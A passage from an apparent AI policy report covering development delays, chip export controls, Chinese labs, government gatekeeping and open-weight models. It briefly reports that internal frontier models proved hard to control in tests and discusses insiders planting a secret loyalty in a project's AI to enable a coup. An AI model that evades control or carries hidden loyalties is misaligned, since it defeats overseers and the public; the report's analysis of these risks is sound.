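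Even if Anthropic had stopped everything, its rivals would have limited the delay. A halt postpones the first dangerous model only if Anthropic would have built it, and by no more than Anthropic's lead over the next company. Metaculus forecasters gave Anthropic a 26.4% chance of developing AGI first. If we use that figure as the chance that Anthropic would build the first dangerous model, and assume it would then lead by at least six weeks, a complete six-week halt delays that model by an average of 0.264 × 42, or about 11 days. With a three-week lead, the average delay is about 5.5 days.

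In its other experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop better ones. This could matter more than the one-time pretraining delay because the wait recurs with every new model. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period of rapid automation would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

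Amodei would like such waiting periods to last 60 to 90 days and to apply to all frontier companies. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed it by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for. These figures all come from the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

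Amodei's stated aims were security and alignment, so the date is only one measure of the delay's value. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, it lowers the chance that a thief suddenly becomes a key actor. That protection works against both foreign intelligence services and criminal gangs, so Anthropic doesn't need to predict which will try. It would also be progress on the promise that companies showed the least progress on in 2025.

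It is harder to tell whether Anthropic gave up much. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outside evaluators may be able to settle this, since Anthropic has begun to give them roughly the same access as employees.

### Why the companies can't simply promise together

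A joint promise would remove much of the pressure on each company, because none would fall behind the others by keeping it, but making one may be illegal. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. They argue that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

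Congress responded to a similar fear in the 1980s by making it easier for American computer companies to do research together. But those companies wanted to produce more, while an agreement to slow down restricts what customers can buy, which is much closer to what antitrust law is meant to prevent. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Until that guidance exists, the possibility of even a weak lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to advise against specific joint promises.

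Even if the law allowed American companies to stop development together, companies outside the agreement could continue. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so the American companies could stop for roughly that long at most before a Chinese developer overtook them. He writes as if a slowdown within the United States could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, and that the United States therefore probably needs an agreement with China.

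## American chip export controls and the rise of Chinese labs

Since 2022 the US government has restricted sales of AI chips to China to try to limit what Chinese developers can train. An American slowdown in AI development would not bind these developers. The restrictions are the most ambitious use so far of compute governance, which means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring chips and data centres.

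### Why a few suppliers matter so much

Very few companies can do each step of making the specialised processors that train large models:

- Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of bottlenecks in the supply chain, gives the leading designer 86% of the market.
- SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that sits beside the processor.
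- TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all of the most advanced processors and does about 90% of the packaging that joins them to their memory.
- ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

A government that can pressure these companies can limit another country's training compute. The United States can forbid Nvidia to sell to a Chinese lab. American law can still apply if the lab designs its own processor and asks TSMC to make it, because the law covers some foreign goods made with American technology, and TSMC depends on American equipment and software. A Chinese manufacturer trying to make the processor would need lithography machines, and the Dutch government does not let ASML sell the most advanced ones to China. The last way around the controls is to rebuild much of the industry in China, which takes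 many years.

Few technologies give export controls as much leverage as chips do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes nuclear-style institutions for AI, notes that many steps in the chip supply chain depend on a single company, whereas between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group watches. However, the United States needs the other producing countries to cooperate. They have done so because they are its allies and share its concern about China, but either the alliances or the shared concern could weaken.

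The controls also work best at the moment of sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that after a sale, officials have no built-in way to check who is using a chip, whether a middleman has resold it, or who is renting it over the internet.

### Four years of changing rules

The October 2022 rule restricted processors that exceeded limits on both how fast they calculated and how fast they exchanged data with other chips. It also restricted equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia kept selling to China by designing the H800, which calculated about as fast as its best processor but exchanged data more slowly. A year later the US government stopped considering how fast chips exchanged data, so the H800 needed a licence too.

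The 2023 revision also restricted sales based on where a buyer was headquartered, not only where the chips were going. Sellers now needed a licence to supply any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. China is under such an embargo, so the rule also covered a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

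In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule. It set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with easier terms for companies from the United States and certain allies. It also placed the first export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. The government formally repealed most of it only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

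Policy on sales to China itself changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government stopped sales of the H20, a weaker processor that Nvidia had designed for China after the 2023 revision, and in July it allowed them again. In January 2026 it opened the way for sales of a much more powerful processor, the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Exporters had to show that the sales would not delay deliveries to American customers, and that China would receive no more than half as many of the chips as American customers had received.

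Those sales have since stopped, and the Chinese government was one of the obstacles. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing wanted its companies to depend less on American technology and withheld approval for large imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed processors to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it announced that it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason or saying whether the halt was permanent.

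Chinese companies had been able to use restricted chips without importing them by renting computing power in foreign data centres. On 19 November 2026 the US government restricted this too. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre that provides companies from China or other embargoed countries with computing power above a set limit. The limit is 12 million on the rule's performance scale, equivalent to about 760 H200s, which rate about 15,800 each. Data centres that already serve such companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

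The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary judged those countries to have a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips being sent on elsewhere.

### Whom analysts expected to lead in China

Three weeks before the first rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The American lead in AI models seemed large too. In June 2023 Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* that Chinese language models were years behind American ones. They pointed to Chinese labs' reliance on foreign research, to censorship and to the chip controls. They were responding to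 warnings that regulating American AI would hand the lead to China.

In June 2023, the obvious Chinese contenders were large, established companies such as Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Baidu, which had launched a rival to ChatGPT that March. DeepSeek did not exist until July, when Liang Wenfeng founded it with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. The fund had reportedly bought about 10,000 Nvidia processors before the controls began.

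### What DeepSeek built

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. To save computation, V3 sends each token, or fragment of text, to a few specialised parts of the network, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one token. Training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter per token, and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total was about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

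According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 processors for 2.788 million processor-hours, or about 57 days with every processor running. At an assumed rent of $2 per processor-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken 30.84 million processor-hours on better processors and performed no better than V3.

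The $5.6 million that became famous as the cost of catching up with the American labs covered only the official training of V3. DeepSeek said in its own report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. *How DeepSeek Did It* adds that it leaves out salaries, data and failed runs. The figure also doesn't reflect what a company has to spend before it can start. Buying 2,048 processors at an assumed $30,000 each would cost about $61 million.

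The figure for the training run is believable, though. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated from the model's size that the run should have taken about 2.5 million processor-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. The company's engineers also deserve some of the credit. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* judged that only three to five other labs had done many of the same optimisations well.

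In January 2025 DeepSeek followed with R1, which it made by training V3 further with reinforcement learning so that the model worked through problems before answering. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* compares R1's published scores with those of OpenAI's o1. R1 scored 79.8% against 79.2% on a mathematics competition, and 49.2% against 48.9% on a set of programming tasks. These margins are too small to show that R1 was better, and o1 scored higher on other tests. But OpenAI had first shown o1 to the public only four months before R1. DeepSeek later said the additional training cost $294,000, not including the cost of V3.

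### Whether the controls failed

Critics saw DeepSeek as proof that the export controls had failed. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* argues that even the most effective hardware controls cannot completely stop a country's models from improving, because researchers keep finding ways to use less computation. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) says that the controls raise Chinese labs' costs and that the labs respond with more efficient models. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds little historical evidence that performance gaps caused by export controls last long.

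Some critics also think the controls created customers for Chinese chipmakers. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". Nvidia had an interest in selling there, but Chinese experts quoted in the state-run Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) likewise predicted that American pressure could speed up the move to domestic chips.

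The timing of DeepSeek's success weakens the claim that the controls failed. Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023, and companies use such chips for years. V3 therefore shows what a very good lab could do with chips that the first rule allowed, but it is much weaker evidence of what the lab could have done without them. Liang said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

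A simple model shows how a shortage of chips could leave Chinese labs steadily behind without their falling further back. *Artificial Intelligence* cites a finding that training compute has doubled about every six months, which is fourfold a year. Suppose that better methods also triple what each unit of compute can achieve every year. The leader's effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. If the leader has *R* times as much compute as a follower that uses the same methods, the follower is behind by

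ln *R* / ln 12 years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. A follower with a third of the leader's compute is about five months behind, and one with a tenth is about eleven months behind. The lag grows only if the shortage gets worse, for example when American companies move to a new generation of processors that Chinese companies can't buy.

The measured gap in 2026 was indeed a matter of months. A pseudonymous analyst, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated it in July, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the strongest Chinese model:

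| How the gap was measured | Estimated Chinese lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest comparable models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, longer trend | 2.9 months |
| Epoch AI's index, nearest comparable models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch AI's index, longer trend | 6.1 months |
| Forecast time for Moonshot to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview of April 2026, on Epoch AI's index | 8.6 months |

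The Artificial Analysis index gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems. Epoch AI's index accounts for the difficulty of each test, which makes it a better guide to general capability. If the trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but would not catch up on Epoch AI's. State of AI reports that Stanford University's 2026 *AI Index* described the gap as effectively closed.

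scaling01 thinks even the larger estimates are probably too small. American companies had not released their strongest models, and they spend longer on safety testing before a release. Even so, a gap of several months is far smaller than analysts described in 2023.

Compute alone can't explain why the gap is so small. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was trained with an eightieth of Grok 4's compute, so according to the simple model it should have been 21 months behind Grok 4, but it was only half a year behind. Unless the compute estimates are wildly wrong, Moonshot must have used its chips much better than xAI did, learned from other companies' models, or both.

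We also can't infer from the gap how Chinese labs would have done without the controls. They might have caught up with the American labs, or they might have worked less hard on efficiency. Smuggling is better evidence of the controls' effect, because companies that had enough chips would have little reason to smuggle them. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is about a million processors, if each needs 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the servers and cooling. Smuggling on this scale means that the controls failed to stop a large number of chips, but also that recent Chinese models probably relied heavily on American hardware.

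Chinese chipmakers have not yet filled the shortage. Huawei's Eric Xu says the company's Ascend processors now outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* describes a forecast that domestic companies will soon dominate. But both governments have largely closed the Chinese market to Nvidia, so a large share of it is little indication of how many chips Chinese labs can get.

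In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the American controls, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, a third of the number of H200s later waiting in Hong Kong. Huawei has probably expanded since then. At an event in September 2026, it brought its next training processor forward by nine months and admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Its chips still trailed Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

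The evidence suggests that the controls delayed Chinese labs by months but did not keep any lab from becoming important. The chip shortage may matter more for using models than for training them. If two countries have equally capable models but one can run ten times as many copies, that country is more powerful, and capability indexes do not measure this advantage.

### Learning from American models

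A lab short of chips can save some training by distillation, which means training its model on a stronger model's answers. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

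Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that in talks that July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

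scaling01 found that Chinese labs had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, despite having less compute. Outsiders can't yet tell why. Large-scale distillation may have begun around then, following may be easier than leading, or Chinese labs may have concentrated on the skills that the index tests.

Which labs could lead depends partly on whether Chinese labs owe their progress mainly to distillation or to their own methods. A lab that relies heavily on distillation needs a more advanced lab to learn from, so it could follow closely for years without being able to take the lead. In that case, the US government would gain most from restricting access to American models. If Chinese labs rely mainly on their own methods, they could pass the American labs once they had enough chips, and the government would gain most from controlling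 chips.

### Which newcomers the controls reach

The controls restrict chip exports to China, whichever company is buying. American officials did not have to predict that a hedge fund manager would found an important AI lab, because the licence requirement applied to DeepSeek from its first day. Restrictions on named companies, which the United States had used earlier against Huawei, would have required officials to notice DeepSeek first. In this respect the controls handled uncertainty about the key actors very well, but they did not stop DeepSeek from becoming an important lab.

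The export controls do nothing about an unexpected lab in an allied country. A new company in Tokyo or Paris that was about to build a dangerous system could buy as many Nvidia processors as it could afford. The AI Diffusion Rule would have given the US government a say over many more buyers. It was most lenient toward allies, but the protests still helped to end it. The November 2026 rule adds five countries because chips might leave them, not because a dangerous lab might appear there.

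The export controls do not apply to American labs. The 2026 Metaculus forecasts gave Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI a combined 81% chance of developing AGI first, so if the first developer is the actor that matters, the chance that the controls cover it is at most 19%. Supporters of the controls would reply that this number is low partly because the controls work. That is a good answer if the main danger is a Chinese lead, but it does not address the danger of a careless American company.

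The controls also depend on the chip supply chain staying concentrated. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that it will for the foreseeable future, since companies spent decades and trillions of dollars building it. That is probably right for the most advanced chips, but Huawei is already exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. If it ever has chips to spare, a lab in a third country could buy them without an American licence. The shortage of Nvidia chips in China would have helped Huawei reach that point.

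### China's own controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

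This is nearly the reverse of the American policy. The United States restricts the inputs to AI to hold back developers from particular countries, while China would restrict AI technology that its own developers have already built. Because the draft lists technologies instead of foreign companies, Beijing would not need to predict which foreign company might become a rival, but the restrictions would only be useful if Chinese technology remained worth having.

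In 2022 American planners thought of China mainly as a buyer of chips and a possible home for rival labs. By late 2026 the Chinese government was also imposing controls of its own. It had kept hundreds of thousands of American processors out of the country and was preparing to decide which Chinese models could be exported. A foreign company that builds its products on Chinese models now has to consider whether Beijing will allow the export of the next one.

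## Governments as developers or gatekeepers of advanced AI

American chip controls and China's planned export rules both leave companies to build AI. A government could also build advanced AI itself, or take over a company that was about to. Planners who had correctly predicted the leading lab would then have to deal with the government instead.

### Proposals for an American national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of this kind in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the US government to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The government might contract with the labs, as the Pentagon does with aircraft makers, without having to buy them, and move the main researchers to a secure site. Aschenbrenner thought the labs guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal them, and that a technology able to decide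 wars belonged under a military-style chain of command. He also hoped that a safe lead over China would give the United States time to slow down when the work became most dangerous.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The Commission wanted multiyear government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for AI in defence supply. Despite the name, companies would have remained the developers. The name is also awkward for a race against China, since the original Manhattan Project raced a German bomb programme that had shrunk to research.

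*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares a national project with leaving AI to lightly regulated companies. It rates the risk of misuse as low under a national project and high under the companies, because a single government project could keep its systems away from terrorists. But it rates the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule as high under a national project and medium under the companies, and the risk of losing control of the AI as high under both. The ratings are judgements, and the institute wants an international halt instead of either.

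### One project or several

The most careful published comparison of one project with several is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. It weighs security and control of the race to build AGI against the danger of concentrating power.

The security argument for merging AI labs into a single project is that thieves would have fewer places to attack. Suppose each of three labs has a 20% chance of losing its model weights to theft, independently of the others. The chance that at least one loses them is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. A single, equally secure project would cut that to 20%. But it would also be a more valuable target, and Forethought expects it to attract more serious attacks. In this invented example, merging the labs still helps unless those attacks raise the project's chance of theft above 49%.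 Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the most skill and would have the strongest motive.

A merger would also end the race between Western labs, which has some benefits: competitors examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. It could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling all Western chips might lengthen the American lead and leave time for a pause. But it might also prompt China to pool its own, and it would be hard to pause a project that politicians had justified by the need to beat China.

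However, a single project would hold far more power than any lab does now. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise and the incentive to expose abuses. The project would not need to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors, so the rest of the world might get much weaker AI. Insiders could also more easily build a secret loyalty to one person into its systems, which would make a coup more likely. The government could write checks and balances into the project but later ignore them, whereas a company that is kept in check by competitors can't simply get rid of them.

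Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising AI development would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It says the question is very unclear and recommends work that would help whether there is one project or several.

Uncertainty about who the key actors will be is another reason to delay merging AI labs. A government can merge several labs later, but it would struggle to recreate independent rivals after a merger. Somebody may steal the labs' model weights in the meantime, but better security at every lab would reduce that risk without committing anyone to a merger.

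### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

So far the US government has bought frontier AI more than it has developed it. Intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare, and thought existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

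On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Alternatively, he might treat the company as indispensable and use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private production for national defence, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

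Anthropic still refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth also designated the company a risk under two different laws, and the courts have split over them:

| Date (2026) | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 27 August | Federal district court, San Francisco | Struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism, and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors |
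| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upheld the other designation, by two votes to one |

The Washington appeals court's majority found it reasonable to worry that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

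For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of military contracts, but the San Francisco ruling stops it from ordering contractors to cut unrelated ties with the company. Neither court had to decide whether the government may force a company to hand over an unrestricted model, because Hegseth carried out his other threat. That question matters most for whether a state could take over a lab's work against its will.

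Anthropic's refusal did not settle how the military will use AI. Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and one developer's refusal prevents a use only if every other capable developer also refuses. Anthropic's limits also existed only in a contract. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude.

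But the government also needed Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that even in August, officials were discussing work with the company on its newer model, Mythos, in sensitive areas. A state that depends on the leading developer can punish it, but will also do itself some harm.

### Who decides on a release

Until 2026, American companies decided for themselves when to release a model. In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described White House plans for a formal government role in vetting all new models. Some officials wanted to see models first but not to block them, and the order Trump signed in June was closer to their view. It called for a "voluntary process" in which labs would share models with the government 30 days before wider release, and ruled out a "licensing regime".

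On 12 June the government banned all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended both models for every user. Anthropic presumably did so because it could not easily check each customer's nationality.

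Two weeks later the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next release. OpenAI planned a limited rollout, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI executives pointed out that the voluntary process in Trump's order did not exist yet (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*).

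Officials and outsiders disagree about how far this control extends. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the lists of partners allowed to use their cybersecurity models. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. But *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the policy group ARI, describes the administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

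Only one directive and one request are well documented, so "regularly" may be too strong. But OpenAI received its request just after a rival had withdrawn its best products, and few companies would treat such a request as optional. The government has therefore become a gatekeeper, at least for the largest American labs, though no law sets out when it may refuse. It has not kept OpenAI or its rival out of the market, and both had newer models on sale by December.

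The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is a task force rather than a national project. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, among others (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its best-known work so far is setting deadlines for the voluntary White House Accord, a coordinating role that leaves the companies in charge of development.

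### What would lapse if the state took over

A safety framework binds only the company that wrote it, and only while the company keeps it in place. If a government agency acquired a lab's weights and staff, it would not have to honour the lab's promises about when to pause or what to test. The dispute over Claude suggests that officials might see some of those promises as obstacles. A lab working under government contract could in principle keep its own rules, but Anthropic lost its military business because it tried to keep two of its rules.

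Laws may not fill the gap. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company runs them. A system that also serves civilian purposes is still subject to the Act, so a commercial lab with some military customers stays covered for its other business. But a secret project that sold nothing to the public could fall outside the Act.

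Outsiders would also know less about a government project. The public can read the emails between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and the four-page memorandum that contained the government's whole justification, because a private company sued and a judge described the evidence. A government project would have no company to bring such a lawsuit. Staff who disclosed classified information to warn of a danger would risk prosecution, which is a much stronger deterrent than losing a job.

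Some measures would remain more useful if governments took control of AI development. Repaired hospital software would still resist an attack even if the attacker's AI came from a government laboratory. Agreements between governments would matter more, because the signatories would control the developers. Legislators could also write safety duties that still apply to a model after an agency takes it over, and have inspectors with security clearances check compliance. Such a clause would be easy to add before a national project exists, but officials running one would have strong reasons to oppose it.

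### Models that never leave the company

Companies can also avoid a check that applies at release by keeping a model internal. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that those models had been hard to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

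A model that a company uses only internally can still do harm. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, points out in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that insiders could misuse it or it could leak to an adversary. An internal model can also speed up the company's own research, so the company could pull far ahead while its public products still looked close to its rivals'. Epoch AI's capability index would not show this lead because it covers only released models.

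Toner proposes assessing the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter. She adds that any check a company must pass before a release will be rushed, because the company wants to launch. ARI similarly wants federal standards to cover internal use, and it wants quarterly confidential reports on how far AI is automating a developer's research. In an emergency, officials could halt development or internal use as well as a release, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. That would give the government more power than it has claimed so far, but with conditions that the June directive lacked.

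A strict release check without oversight of internal use could make matters worse. The harder it is to get a model approved, the more a company gains from using it privately, where the government would know less about it.

### Countries other than the United States and China

Middle powers, meaning countries with influence but no frontier AI developer, matter most today as suppliers to the chip industry. Examples include the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which have so far mostly supported American policy. Using their position in the supply chain against the United States would be risky, since ASML and TSMC depend on American technology and all three countries rely on American protection.

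Hosting data centres gives a government less leverage. It can inspect the buildings or cut off their electricity, but a developer can copy its model's weights to another country. The host country also has to import the chips, and Malaysia and Brazil now depend on American licences to do so.

A coalition could give such countries a formal say. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines whether several governments should build AGI together. One of its models is Intelsat, the American-led consortium that built a global satellite network starting in the 1960s and tied members' votes to their investment. Rose Hadshar of Forethought discusses the Intelsat model as a way to treat AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon. Forethought considers the series unfinished and does not currently plan to continue it.

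The main difficulty is that the United States would have to share control of something its companies can already build. It might agree if it needed money, electricity or chipmaking equipment that its partners could withhold. The Netherlands, which supplies chipmaking equipment, would therefore have much more bargaining power than a country that could offer only political support.

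## Open-weight models and developers nobody had listed

Criminal gangs and countries that can't negotiate a place in an AGI project can still download an open-weight model. Whoever publishes the strongest open weights is therefore a key actor. In 2023 the main supplier was Meta. By 2026 the strongest open weights came from several Chinese companies, two of which, DeepSeek and Moonshot, were founded only in 2023.

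### From Llama to Chinese models

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, as the first open model to approach the frontier. A year later Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which Epoch AI rated level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini seven weeks later.

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that many Chinese labs first built their models on Llama and its architecture. Their models soon outperformed Llama. On Epoch AI's index, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick of April 2025 scored two points below the open model that Alibaba released the same month. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark only through an API, so customers could send requests to the model on Meta's computers but did not get its weights.

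Some Chinese labs have also begun to keep weights back, either permanently or for a few weeks:

| Developer | Notable open-weight releases | Released without weights, at least at first |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2 (July 2023), Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024), Llama 4 (April 2025) | Muse Spark (April 2026) |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B (April 2025), Qwen 3.8 27B (August 2026) | Qwen3-Max (September 2025), Qwen 3.6 Plus (spring 2026) |
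| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024), R1 (January 2025), V4 Pro (April 2026) | – |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 (July 2025), Kimi K2.6 (April 2026), Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) |
| Z.ai, also called Zhipu | GLM-5 (February 2026), GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) |

Alibaba's small open models are so good that its closed flagships matter less than they might seem to. Willison (2026) notes that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point behind GLM-5.2, which has about 28 times as many parameters. A model with 27 billion parameters can run on a good desktop computer.

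New developers also keep appearing from outside the AI industry. Fortune (2026) reports that Meituan, best known for food delivery, built a model that performed about as well as those OpenAI and Anthropic released that February. Meituan says it trained the model entirely on Chinese-made processors. A planner who listed every AI laboratory in China in 2023 could have missed Meituan.

### What each debate assumed

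In 2023 and 2024, American officials debated whether to restrict open-weight models. President Biden ordered a study in October 2023, and in July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended monitoring the models but not restricting them for the time being. Meta was the obvious company to restrict, so the debate mostly assumed that the important releases would come from companies subject to American law.

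A restriction on Meta would have had some effect in China, since labs there were building on Llama. But it would have done little to limit the models those labs could train themselves by 2026. How much it covered depended on imposing it early, while the main supplier of open-weight models was still American.

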